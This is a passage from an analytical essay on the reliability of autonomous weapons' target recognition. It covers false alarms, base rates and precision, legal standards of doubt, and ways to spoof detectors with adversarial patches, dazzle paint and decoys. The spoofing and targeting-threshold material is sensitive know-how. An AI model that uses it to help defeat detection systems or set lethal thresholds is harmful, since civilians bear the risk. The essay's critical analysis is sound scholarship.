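A commercial system made a similar mistake at Kenwood High School in Maryland on 20 October 2025. Omnilert's software, connected to more than 7,000 cameras across the school district, flagged a teenager's bag of crisps as a gun. *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School*, published by Security Sales & Integration, reports that the company blamed the lighting, the colours of the bag and the way the student held it. Security staff cancelled the alert, but the principal did not know, and police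 came. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that four students are suing and say officers handcuffed them at gunpoint. One incident does not give an error rate, but it shows that a correct human review can fail to stop the response to a false alarm.

Detectors that don't use cameras can also misidentify objects. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) describes how a school switched off a detector that used Wi-Fi signals after it repeatedly mistook everyday items for guns.

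All these systems viewed people from nearby. From 100 metres or more, a person covers only a few pixels, and a rifle is much narrower than the person carrying it. The surveillance results are therefore little evidence that a drone searching for riflemen from that height would work. The drone would need to fly lower or carry a much stronger lens, and its maker would have to test it again in that configuration.

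### Maven and human analysts

The best-known military figures come from the Pentagon's Project Maven. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that, a week after combat trials began, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time in tests, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of that reporting, adds that the training data emphasised deserts and that the success rate fell in other surroundings.

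The tests in the two reports may have used different objects and sensors, so Maven did not necessarily get worse between them. Both figures are also dated. Detectors and vision-language models have improved considerably since 2024, and a system with newer software and broader training data could perform quite differently. The old comparison counts only correct identifications, so it does not show how often the analysts or the software reported a tank where there was none.

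People make mistakes too. Trained analysts failed about one time in six, and they were presumably not under fire. People also confuse weapons with harmless objects. In *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (Correll et al., 2002), volunteers played a video game in which they had to shoot men holding guns and spare men holding things such as phones or wallets. Under time pressure, the players mistakenly shot unarmed black men more often than unarmed white men.

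A fair comparison would give people and software the same pictures, the same time and the same penalty for each kind of mistake. Even then, equal error rates would not make them interchangeable. Two analysts may disagree about a strange shadow, which can prompt a closer look, whereas a hundred drones running the same software would tend to misread it in the same way.

### Why field results fall short of test results

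In *Known Unknowns*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2021) argues that autonomous systems depend on data that are complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data used in development. Such data are hard to collect in war. The report concludes that the systems' failures will be "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate".

Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* distinguishes errors found in testing from errors that testing misses. If tests show that a camera confuses trees with civilians, soldiers can watch for the mistake. If an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of radiators for a group of people, and this never happened in testing, soldiers may learn of it only after the shooting. The article also describes an October 2020 demonstration in which a company executive boasted that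 an algorithm could tell military from civilian vehicles, though the video marked a walking person and a tree as identical targets.

New terrain is one cause of recognition errors. Venkat and Anjali set a standard detector's threshold at one mountain location and used the same threshold at others, where false alarms ran at 1.7 to 3.4 times the intended rate. When a second, smaller model re-examined the 16 most promising places in each picture, recall rose from 45 to 54 per cent, but false alarms did not reliably fall.

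Test pictures can also be too similar to training pictures. In the version of a mountain-rescue collection that Venkat and Anjali downloaded, 66 of the 103 test pictures were exact copies of training pictures. Their own small detector found 33 per cent of the people in a thermal collection when frames from the same recordings appeared in both training and testing, but only 12 per cent when they used each recording for either training or testing, not both. They call this comparison exploratory, and other differences between the two tests may account for some of the drop.

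A detector that does well on a benchmark can still perform poorly in a real search. Manzini and Murphy (2023), in *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR*, ran a detector on drone pictures from the search for Patricia Wu-Murad, who had gone missing in Japan. The detector had matched the best published results on its benchmark, with 84 per cent recall and 79 per cent precision, but in the search pictures it labelled rocks and tree limbs as people and missed members of the search team. It produced no useful lead from 18,759 frames.

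Partial concealment caused many of these difficulties, and a different sensor can help. Venkat and Anjali cite a drone that combined thermal images taken along its path to see through foliage. It found 38 of 42 hidden people with one false alert. But it flew at about 35 metres and one metre per second, and it needed people to stay still, conditions an armed force could seldom count on over a battlefield. In the forest tests described in *Query-Composition Sensitivity*, 63 to 79 per cent of the false "person" boxes from three detectors overlapped people's belongings. A rucksack mistaken for a person might give rescuers a useful clue, but an armed drone could fire at it. An enemy who deliberately creates misleading signs makes all these problems worse.

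Some training datasets leave out whole regions and the objects common there. *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (2026) found that public weapon datasets mostly show guns and knives in places outside India. Its researchers recorded 15 scenes with iron, wooden and plastic rods. A detector trained only on the public datasets would not have learned what a rod looks like in an Indian street, whether as a weapon or as building material.

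More pictures would help with terrain, weather and missing objects, but not with labels that record appearance instead of legal status. The person who labels a picture "soldier" usually cannot know whether the figure is a medic, a prisoner or a hunter. *HMD Vision-based Teleoperating UGV and UAV for Hostile Environment using Deep Learning* (2016) explicitly equated appearance with status. Its software classified anyone with a gun as a "probable terrorist" and anyone without one as a civilian, and displayed a percentage beside each box. The paper acknowledged that developers could design the software to separate armed servicemen from armed strangers.

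### Unequal errors across groups

An average error rate can hide a higher rate for some groups of people. *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li et al., 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors of the kind used in research on self-driving cars. The detectors' miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. Children are smaller, so they cover fewer pixels at the same distance, and the problem would probably be at least as severe from the air. If a weapon used such a detector to check for civilians before an attack, it would overlook children more often than adults.

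Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, found that many face recognition algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some groups as for others, though the size of the differences varied greatly between algorithms. Children and elderly people were falsely matched more often than middle-aged adults. Developers have improved the technology since then. False matches are especially dangerous in targeting because they can identify a stranger as a wanted person.

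Neither of the studies described above, on aerial detection and military vehicles, tested a weapon or reported separate error rates for children, disabled people or people in local dress. The image collections usually label a person only as "person" or "soldier", so a tester would have to add new labels to calculate such rates. Mistakes might arise because a crutch or walking stick is long and thin like a rifle, a wheelchair changes the outline of the body, and a loose robe can hide the hands. The published military studies do not measure how often these things mislead a targeting system.

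In *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) warn that training data may not accurately capture different people. If the data lack detail about who is in the pictures, testing has the same limitation, and adding the detail takes time and money. They also want developers to ask whether a recognition system can tell that someone is wounded, surrendering or otherwise out of action. Measuring how often it can would require many labelled pictures of people in those conditions, taken from the heights and angles at which the weapon would operate.

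### Secret test results

The public learned of the 60 per cent figure for Maven and the 90 per cent figure for Lavender from journalists. Outsiders generally don't know how many false positives and false negatives a weapon in service produces at the threshold in use, broken down by type of target, distance, weather and terrain. They would need these figures to judge how well it recognises targets. Armed forces have a reason to keep them secret, since an enemy who knew that a weapon failed in dust or at a certain distance could exploit the weakness.

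As a compromise, Conn and colleagues propose a public international database that would describe autonomous functions and their known risks in general terms. The developers of each weapon would keep a much fuller record, including its limitations and the issues to examine in testing. They expect these fuller records to remain mostly confidential or secret. The public could then read that inaccurate recognition may lead a weapon to attack the wrong people, but only those with access to the secret record could find out how often a particular weapon does this.

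## What an error rate means in numbers and in law

Even if an armed force published its weapon's error rates, they would not be enough to work out what share of the people it attacked were lawful targets. That share also depends on how many of the people in the area are lawful targets, so the same detector can be right about most of the people it identifies as targets in one village and wrong about most of them in the next.

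### From error rates to precision

Three numbers determine a system's precision, the share of its flags that are right. The detection rate (or recall), d, is the share of permitted targets that the system flags. The false positive rate, f, is the share of protected people that it flags. The base rate, b, is the share of permitted targets among everyone it observes. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, combines them:

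precision = (d × b) ÷ (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose a drone observes 1,000 people, correctly flags 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the civilians. If 50 of the people are fighters, the drone flags 45 of them and 19 of the 950 civilians. So 45 of its 64 flags are correct, a precision of 70 per cent. If only 10 are fighters, it flags 9 of them and about 20 civilians, and its precision drops to 31 per cent. The table adds two more extreme cases. Its figures are averages over many missions, so some are fractions.

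| People in the area | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 fighters, 10 civilians | 45 | 0.2 | 99.6% |
| 50 fighters, 950 civilians | 45 | 19 | 70% |
| 10 fighters, 990 civilians | 9 | 19.8 | 31% |
| 1 fighter, 999 civilians | 0.9 | 20 | 4% |

If 10 of the 1,000 people in the area are fighters, the drone classifies about 979 people correctly, so the manufacturer could truthfully call it 98 per cent accurate. Nearly all of those 979 are civilians whom it leaves alone. But more than two thirds of the people it flags are also civilians.

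In war nobody knows the base rate exactly. A commander who sends out a drone because the civilians have left is assuming the base rate in the top row of the table. If 940 civilians then return, precision falls from 99.6 to 70 per cent, and halving the software's false positive rate would raise it only to 83 per cent. Better information about who is in the area can therefore matter more than a better detector.

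*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools that predict violent crime, uses the ratio of the detection rate to the false positive rate. For the imagined drone, this ratio is 90 divided by 2, or 45. At a base rate of 1 per cent, a tool needs a ratio of 99 for half its flags to be right. For nine in ten to be right, it needs a ratio of 891, which at a 90 per cent detection rate allows about one false positive per 1,000 civilians. The paper estimates a ratio of only 4.3 for COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to assess defendants. Predicting what a person will do is harder than recognising a rifle, so a system that predicts hostile intent might do no better than COMPAS.

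High precision can still leave a substantial risk to civilians. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), which studies mass screening, distinguishes the chance that a flagged person is a target from the chance that a system flags at least one innocent person. If the drone's false positive rate were 0.1 per cent, its precision with 50 fighters in the area would be 98 per cent. But if its errors were independent, it would have a 61 per cent chance of flagging at least one of the 950 civilians.

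### Adding a second sign

A designer could program the drone to flag only people who show two signs of being a fighter. Suppose the second sign has the same error rates as the first, and the errors are independent. In the area with 50 fighters, about 40 of the 45 fighters who showed the first sign would also show the second. Of the 19 civilians who showed the first sign, 2 per cent, or an average of 0.4 people, would also show the second. Precision would rise to 99 per cent.

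A second sign helps much less if it tends to be wrong in the same cases as the first. Software that looks for a rifle and software that looks for an armed person's posture may both misread the same blurred outline. If half of the 19 civilians also pass the second test, precision is only 81 per cent.

Testing each sign separately would give the same results in both cases, because each sign still has a false positive rate of 2 per cent. Testers have to test both signs on the same people to find out how often the signs fail together. They also need to count the fighters the drone misses, which is now about 10 of the 50 instead of 5.

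Requiring more matching attributes brings diminishing returns. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* shows, using a model, that false positives fall very quickly as a system requires more matches. But once it requires more than a typical target displays, it also starts to miss many real targets, which offsets part of the gain in precision.

### Repeated looks

A drone that circles for an hour may classify the same person many times. If it attacks after a single positive result, each look gives it another chance to make a mistake. With a false positive rate of 2 per cent per look, the chance that it flags a particular civilian at least once in 20 independent looks is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33 per cent. Among 950 civilians the drone would flag about 316, along with practically all 50 fighters. Precision, the share of flagged people who are fighters, would be 14 per cent.

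The extra looks would help if the drone instead needed three positive results out of 20 to flag someone. It would then flag only about 7 of the civilians and still find nearly every fighter, for a precision of about 88 per cent.

Both calculations again assume independent errors, but neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical. A walking stick that resembles a rifle in one frame will probably resemble one in the next. If every mistake were repeated in every frame, the drone would flag the same 19 civilians whether it needed one positive result or 20. Correlated errors therefore limit the harm from acting on a single flag, but they also reduce the benefit of requiring more. Errors per image are thus a poor guide to the risk to a person whom the drone watches for an hour, and testers need to measure errors per person per mission to estimate that risk.

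### How certain an attacker should be

Decision theory gives a simple way to set a threshold. Let p be the probability that a person is a permitted target, L1 the loss from a wrongful attack, and L2 the loss from wrongly holding fire.

- Attacking is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × L1.
- Holding fire is wrong with probability p, so its expected loss is p × L2.

Attacking has the lower expected loss when (1 − p) × L1 is less than p × L2. Rearranged, this becomes:

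attack only if p > L1 ÷ (L1 + L2)

If killing a civilian and sparing a fighter are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. It rises to 90 per cent if killing a civilian is nine times as bad, and to 99 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. With 50 fighters in the area, the imagined drone's precision is 70 per cent, which would justify attacking everyone it flags only if killing a civilian were less than about 2.4 times as bad as sparing a fighter. With 10 fighters, attacking everyone it flags would be justified only if sparing a fighter were more than twice as bad as killing a civilian.

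Precision is also an average over everyone flagged. The classification might be almost certainly right for some of them and little better than a guess for those who only just reached the threshold. The formula should be applied to each person's own probability, so a list with a precision of 95 per cent may still contain people whom nobody should attack.

The derivation allows only two choices, but a commander can often keep watching or send a second drone. When a fighter who escapes now can be attacked later, the loss from holding fire is smaller and the threshold for attack rises. If a suspected mortar crew is about to shell a crowded hospital, that loss is much larger. Where it is four times the loss from a wrongful attack, the threshold falls to a 20 per cent chance that the person is a fighter, so most people near the threshold would be civilians.

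### The rule on doubt and "reasonable certainty"

The law of war is hard to reconcile with a 20 per cent threshold, because an attacker who is in doubt about a person must treat that person as a civilian. High stakes may justify accepting more risk to bystanders, but they do not change the status of someone who is probably a civilian. The rule on doubt therefore sets a lower limit on the number the formula produces.

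The limit has no agreed value. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue that armies have always attacked despite some doubt. At the conference that drafted the Protocol, some delegates wanted a sharper presumption that soldiers would find easier to understand, but the conference rejected the amendments. Schmitt and Schauss also reject a single fixed threshold. They express their approach in formulae, but warn against treating these as "mechanical deterministic calculations".

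A US military document declassified in 2009 defines positive identification as "reasonable certainty" that the object of attack is a legitimate military target, and Israel described its 2014 attacks in Gaza in similar terms. Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* interprets the phrase as a sliding scale, on which senior officers with good intelligence, plenty of time and no threat to their troops may need to be almost certain, while a soldier under fire may act with much less certainty.

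The same article quotes the ICRC as saying that the decision must take account of urgency and of the harm a mistake is likely to cause, whether to the attacker's forces or to protected people. Those harms correspond closely to L2 and L1, so the formula captures part of what lawyers mean by a reasonable decision, but it does not settle how to value the harms. Military lawyers disagree about whether numbers help. John Merriam, an American officer, objects that the word "certainty" wrongly suggests a specific quantity of evidence, while the law professor Geoffrey Corn has proposed definite standards of proof for different situations. According to the Lieber Institute, the revised US manual disclaims any "fixed standard of evidence or proof".

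An autonomous weapon still needs a numerical threshold of certainty. Its designers and commanders have plenty of time to choose one, which puts them at the end of the sliding scale that demands more certainty, but they know nothing about the individuals the weapon will encounter. They could program the threshold to vary with urgency, but the weapon would then have to assess urgency as well as status. A single high threshold would be simpler and safer for civilians, but commanders would have to accept that the weapon would sometimes hold fire when a soldier could lawfully shoot.

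### When a score is a probability

The formula requires a probability, but a detector produces a score. The score can be used as a probability only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that about 90 per cent of the people who score 0.9 belong to the category, about 60 per cent of those who score 0.6 do, and so on. A detector can rank people well without being calibrated. If it gave every fighter a score of 0.6 and every civilian 0.5, the ranking would be perfect, but the scores would be wrong as probabilities.

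Calibration can also fail when a detector is used in a place with a different share of fighters. Suppose engineers calibrate it on test pictures in which half the people are fighters. A picture that scores 0.9 is then nine times as likely to come from a fighter as from a civilian. In the area with 50 fighters among 1,000 people, there are 19 civilians for every fighter. The odds that a person who scores 0.9 is a fighter are therefore 9 to 19, a chance of only 32 per cent. With 10 fighters in the area, the chance is 8 per cent. The detector still distinguishes fighters from civilians as well as it did before, but anyone who treats 0.9 as a probability will badly overestimate the chance that an attack is lawful.

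Engineers can correct for this if they know the new base rate, but in war they usually have to guess it. They also need to check the corrected scores against people whose true status is known. Establishing a person's status is difficult during the fighting, and harder after a strike has killed them.

Similarly, a score of 80 on Lavender's scale of 1 to 100 did not necessarily mean an 80 per cent chance that the person was a militant.

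### SKYNET

SKYNET was an experimental US National Security Agency (NSA) program that searched Pakistani phone records for al-Qaeda couriers. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces the agency's June 2012 slides. They show both the system's error rates and the size of the population it searched, which the public can rarely see together.

The NSA's analysts knew of only seven phones that belonged to couriers. They trained software to tell these phones from others by 80 features of how they were used, such as travel patterns and incoming calls. To test it, they left out each courier's phone in turn, trained the software on the other six and checked whether it could find the seventh, using 100,000 randomly chosen phones for comparison. At a threshold that missed half the couriers, the best early version wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of the random phones. The analysts then added phone numbers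 from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and the rate fell to 0.008 per cent.

The NSA ran the software on about 55 million phones. At that scale, a rate of 0.18 per cent gives 99,000 false flags and a rate of 0.008 per cent gives 4,400. The slides do not give the number of couriers. If there were 1,000, the software would have found 500 of them. Its precision would have been 0.5 per cent at the higher rate and 10 per cent at the lower one. For half the flags to be right even at the lower rate, Pakistan would have had to contain about 8,800 couriers.

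Grothoff and Porup (2016), in *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*, got a larger figure of 15,000 for the lower rate because they applied that rate to Pakistan's whole population of about 192 million, although the NSA had scanned only 55 million phones. Their title also goes further than the evidence. The slides present preliminary results about couriers, whom an intelligence agency may prefer to follow rather than kill. No slide shows that a score led to a strike, and Grothoff and Porup concede that outsiders don't know what happened to the people flagged.

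The rates are based on very little data. In a sample of 100,000, a rate of 0.008 per cent is eight phones. With only seven known couriers, a measured detection rate of about half is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 20 to 80 per cent. Patrick Ball, a statistician who has testified at war crimes tribunals, told Grothoff and Porup that the test was "ridiculously optimistic" if the agency had used the same records for training and testing. The slides describe leaving each courier out of the training data in turn, but they don't make clear whether the random phones used for training were also used for testing. Ball's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the seven couriers came from one connected group while the random phones came from all over the country, so the software may have learned to recognise that group and would overlook couriers who behaved differently.

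In the full scan, 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already under NSA surveillance, when chance alone would have produced fewer than one. This is independent evidence that the ranking was far better than random, and analysts looking for leads might have found it useful. But the status of the other 479 users was unknown, and surveillance did not prove that the 21 were couriers.

The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore apparently belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The Intercept's copy of the slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda and an employee of Al Jazeera. Zaidan travelled to interview militants, so the software could have measured his movements perfectly and still misclassified him as a member.

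George Danezis, a computer scientist at University College London, told Grothoff and Porup that the results would be much better if the agency applied the software only to people close to known suspects. Suppose it had searched 55,000 such phones, of which 1 per cent belonged to couriers. At the higher false positive rate, 74 per cent of the phones it flagged would have been couriers' phones. But the false positive rate would probably rise, because a suspect's relatives and drivers travel more like him than a random Pakistani does. According to the slides, the search scanned all the phones and did not follow chains of calls from known suspects.

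Lavender shows how a higher base rate raises precision. If 10 per cent of the 37,000 people marked at its peak were marked in error, it had wrongly marked 3,700 of Gaza's roughly 2.3 million residents, a false positive rate of about 0.16 per cent. That is close to SKYNET's higher figure, but Lavender's reported precision was 90 per cent, mainly because the Israeli army was looking for tens of thousands of people in a small territory, while the NSA was looking for a few couriers in a very large one.

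### The drone in the command post

Just Security describes an investigation by the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal into more than 100 coalition airstrikes in northern Iraq. Some civilians had died because they were near a legitimate target, while many others had apparently been mistaken for combatants because of poor intelligence. The law permits proportionate civilian deaths near a target, but lawyers disagree about whether the same reasoning covers civilians whom a weapon is expected to target by mistake.

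Nathan Wood's *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* describes an attack on an enemy headquarters stipulated to be important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside, including five to ten civilians, and slightly endanger the office building next door. An armed drone sent inside would recognise the soldiers by their combat dress and kill them all, but it would kill only the three to five civilians whose mops or telephones it mistook for weapons.

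The drone is a poor detector, since it flags about half of the civilians it observes. Its precision is high in the example because nearly everyone in the building is a soldier. If there were 40 soldiers and 8 civilians, it would kill all 40 soldiers and about 4 civilians, a precision of 91 per cent. In the area with 950 civilians, the same error rate would produce about 475 false positives.

Wood argues that using the drone respects distinction because distinction governs attacks, not weapons. The commander directs the attack at the headquarters, which is a military objective, and the drone can be confined to it more tightly than the blast of a bomb. He argues that launching the drone is no more a violation than dropping the bomb, since either commander would have the same aim and know that civilians will die. When the drone later shoots a cleaner, no person is acting who could break the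 law, and in Wood's view a machine only executes a process, like a missile following its programming. He adds that a bomb cannot distinguish between people at all, so anyone who condemned the drone for distinguishing badly would have to condemn the bomb too. Since attackers must minimise civilian harm, he concludes that the commander would be obliged to use the drone.

In Wood's example, the drone recognises every soldier by combat dress, so its search for weapons leads it to kill cleaners and secretaries but no additional soldiers. These civilian deaths are not necessary to reach the military target. By Wood's own reasoning, the duty to minimise harm would therefore require the commander to switch off weapon recognition before launch if he could. Wood could fix the example by putting some of the soldiers in civilian clothes, so that the drone needed weapon recognition to find them.

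Critics object that the bomb kills a secretary because she is in the building, whereas the drone kills her because it has classified her as a target. Article 51 forbids making civilians the object of attack, and it allows proportionate harm to them only when that harm is incidental. Infantry sent into the same building could not shoot a secretary just because the headquarters was a lawful target. They would need a reason to think that she was one herself. The drone also fires only at people and leaves the building standing, which makes it harder to describe the building as the object of attack.

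The ICRC does not discuss Wood's example, but its position leads to the opposite conclusion. It counts a separate attack each time an autonomous weapon selects and engages a person or object. It says that activating a weapon against military vehicles would be an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes. By the same reasoning, a commander who expects a drone to select three to five civilians may not launch it, even if the total number of deaths would be proportionate. The ICRC also maintains that legal status is hard to reduce entirely to a quantitative formula, so it would not accept a high precision figure as a substitute for judgement about the people targeted.

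The law on mistakes does not resolve the dispute. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, reports that some scholars think any attack directed at civilians breaches distinction, even by mistake, while others would excuse an honest and reasonable error. She finds modest support for the lenient reading in court decisions and in the positions of Israel, New Zealand and the United States. In her example, villagers with machetes flee towards a military base at night. If human sentries wrongly confirm that the villagers are hostile and the commander could do nothing more to check, she thinks it defensible to say that firing on them breaks no rule. If an autonomous system fires without human confirmation, she finds a breach, because the commander did not do everything feasible to verify the target.

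Wood's commander could not easily plead an honest mistake. That plea requires a false belief, and he correctly believes that the drone will shoot several civilians, though he does not know which ones. He would have to argue that these deaths are incidental to an attack on the headquarters.

Wood must therefore assume that the whole mission is one attack and that the building's status determines how the law treats every shot fired inside it. He must also assume that the commander can predict how many errors the drone will make, though few published tests would support such a prediction, and that the bomb is a lawful alternative. These assumptions are least plausible outdoors. No commander could lawfully bomb everyone in the area with 50 fighters and 950 civilians, so the drone's use would not be lawful merely because it would flag only 19 civilians.

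Supporters of the ICRC's position must assume that each selection is legally a separate attack, although the ICRC acknowledges that views differ on what an attack is. They must also accept that the ICRC's rule could allow a commander to drop the bomb but not to launch the drone, even though the bomb would kill more civilians. They can reply that the commander may have other options, and that a rule permitting expected misidentification would be dangerous in the many situations less clear-cut than Wood's. Both replies are reasonable, but if the bomb really is the only alternative and the commander drops it, more civilians will still die than if the rule had allowed the drone.

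They also need to explain why sending in infantry is not indiscriminate, given that soldiers are expected to make errors too. Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, attribute nearly half of civilian casualties during the war in Afghanistan to human misidentification. They also cite experiments in which people holding a gun were more likely to see guns in other people's hands. An army that sends tired soldiers into a city can predict that some will shoot civilians, even if it cannot say which ones. The ICRC's side can answer that each soldier is bound by the law and has to judge each person before firing, whereas the drone's user makes no further judgement after launch. This legal difference is real, but it does not show that the soldiers would kill fewer civilians. Trabucco and Heller say that no one has systematically compared people and machines on the same identification tasks, and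 they want researchers to do so.

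## Deceiving a system about status

Spoofing means deliberately causing a system to perceive a false status. Enemies in war will try to do this, but a test's error rate describes how often a system fails when nobody is trying to make it fail. A weapon that rarely errs in testing may err almost every time against someone who has found a trick that works.

### Hiding, faking protection and framing

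A deceiver may want to make a tank or a soldier look like nothing of interest, so that the weapon ignores it. They may also want to disguise a permitted target as something the weapon must spare, such as an ambulance, or to make a protected person or object look like a permitted target, so that the weapon attacks it.

All of these deceptions are easier when the weapon follows a fixed rule that the enemy knows. If it attacks anything shaped like a tank, a tank crew needs only to disguise its tank's shape. If it spares vehicles that transmit a medical signal, the crew can transmit one. If it attacks people who carry rifles, someone can make a civilian appear to carry one. The enemy can often work out the rule by watching what the weapon strikes and what it spares. Soldiers follow rules too, but they can also become suspicious for reasons the enemy could not have learned in advance.

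Hiding usually makes the attacker miss a target. Faking protected status harms civilians over time, because soldiers who have come under fire from a false ambulance will trust real ones less. Framing is the most serious for civilians because it turns the weapon directly on them. The victims may not know that anything about them looks different, in which case they can't correct it. The party that framed them risks none of its own people, and its enemy wastes ammunition and takes the blame for the deaths.

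### Printed patterns

Most published research concerns hiding from detectors. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern designed to lower a detector's confidence score for whatever carries it. Recent aerial tests of these patches have used civilian vehicles.

In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested such patterns on cars in a side street. They also tested a training method meant to make detectors resist the patterns. The table gives the detectors' average confidence that a car was there. A detector usually reports an object only if its confidence is at least 0.5.

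| Detector | No pattern | Printed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Extra training on pictures of the street | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| Extra training with the ARMOR defence | 0.92 | 0.75 |

The defence worked well against a pattern whose designer did not know about it. The researchers then designed digital patterns using their access to the trained detectors. A pattern aimed at the detector with ordinary extra training cut that detector's confidence to 0.14 and reduced the confidence of three other defences built on it to 0.30 or less. ARMOR's confidence fell to 0.62 against a pattern aimed at it, and to 0.48 against the strongest version. An enemy with a copy of the software could therefore push even the best defence slightly below the usual threshold, on average.

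A pattern placed on a car can confuse a detector even if it wasn't designed to. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) inserted adversarial patterns into pictures, which cut a detector's mean average precision from 56 to 6 per cent. A random pattern of the same size cut it to 20 per cent, so covering part of the car accounted for nearly three quarters of the drop. Woo and Lee also present outdoor results, which they credit to an earlier study, in which printed patterns left the detector with between 20 and 75 per cent of its normal confidence.

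*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) compared each adversarial pattern with an ordinary decal of the same size. In computer-generated aerial pictures, the patterns hid at most 2.6 percentage points more vehicles from any of four detectors than the ordinary decal did. Software that outlines vehicles pixel by pixel was more vulnerable. The largest difference was about 60 points, but that program had properly found only 27 per cent of the vehicles to begin with. Against one outlining program, with the camera almost overhead, the pattern's success rate fell from 69 per cent at heights of 19 to 30 metres to 4 per cent at 50 to 63 metres.

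The same researchers printed a decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and took 21 pairs of photographs at simulated heights within the range they had studied. The decal did not hide the vehicle in any pair, but with so few photographs, its true success rate could still be as high as 13 per cent. The researchers warn against applying the result to full-size vehicles outdoors.

The results differ partly because the tasks differed. Wang and colleagues attacked detectors at a single street, using pictures from that street. Shrestha and colleagues needed one decal to work on many vehicles from many heights and angles. When they fitted a pattern to a single picture, under the same printing limits, it erased 26 per cent of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal, compared with 3 per cent for the general-purpose decal. Some detectors are thus proven to be vulnerable to printed patterns in known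 conditions, but the patterns are a much less certain way to hide a vehicle from a drone that might come from anywhere. None of these tests used a military vehicle or a weapon's own software.

Researchers have tested framing less often. In 2017, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a turtle that an image classifier labelled as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. The classifier was general-purpose and is now old, so the figure is weak evidence about current targeting systems. The test does show that software can classify a harmless object as a weapon even when people still see it as a turtle.

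### Marines in a box and lorries in stripes

Some deceptions need no calculation. Paul Scharre, an American writer on military technology, describes one in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), and Task & Purpose retells it in *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a system to warn a squad that people were approaching. Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to touch the system undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling audibly, and one walked behind a fir tree he had stripped.

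The software had learned what walking people looked like and little else. This is an anecdote from one small trial, and it doesn't include a detection rate for people who walked normally. Scharre said that the result did not represent what the technology could do in 2023, and detectors have improved since. But the Marines found several tricks in only a day, and if engineers added boxes and somersaults to the training data, other soldiers would try new ones.

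Russia appears to be trying a similar approach in Ukraine. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes military lorries painted with white stripes or swirls, including on the wheels. Russian crews had already laid old tyres on the wings of bombers. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models had difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on top.

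Nobody has published a measurement of how well the stripes work. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas expects them to confuse software that wasn't trained on striped lorries, but says in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that any particular paint scheme would have a "brief shelf life", because engineers could retrain the software on thousands of pictures of it. A Ukrainian drone commander, Major Mykola Kolesnyk, said in UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* that his unit would hit the vehicles however the Russians painted them. He has an obvious reason to say so, but he may well be right where a pilot is watching the video, since stripes make a lorry easier for a person to spot.

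Newdick suggests that drones could learn to target the stripes, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. This would counter the stripes' use as camouflage, but it would also let someone make a civilian lorry look like a target by painting it the same way.

### Decoys and false signals

A decoy makes a worthless object look like a permitted target. Unlike framing, it doesn't have to endanger anyone, though a strike on a decoy can kill people nearby.

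On 26 January 2026 a Russian loitering munition hit a full-size model of an F-16 fighter at an airfield about 125 miles from the front, according to SOFX's *Russia’s Rubicon Drone Unit Strikes Decoy F-16 at Ukrainian Airfield* (2026). The report does not establish whether a person or software chose the target. Ukraine's decoys vary widely in quality. Euromaidan Press (2026) reports that some units build them from junk, small workshops produce fake vehicles and weapons, and foreign companies sell some of the most convincing inflatable ones.

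Russia uses decoys against Ukraine's air defences. Associated Press' *Operation False Target*, a 2024 investigation, found that a Russian factory was making hundreds of decoy drones alongside armed ones. Ukrinform's *AP*, a summary of the investigation, says that unarmed decoys then made up more than half of the drones Russia sent, and that radar could not distinguish them from armed ones. Ukrainian crews had seconds to decide whether to use scarce ammunition on each drone. Automating that decision would not help if radar were the only source of information, because software cannot recover a difference the sensor did not record.

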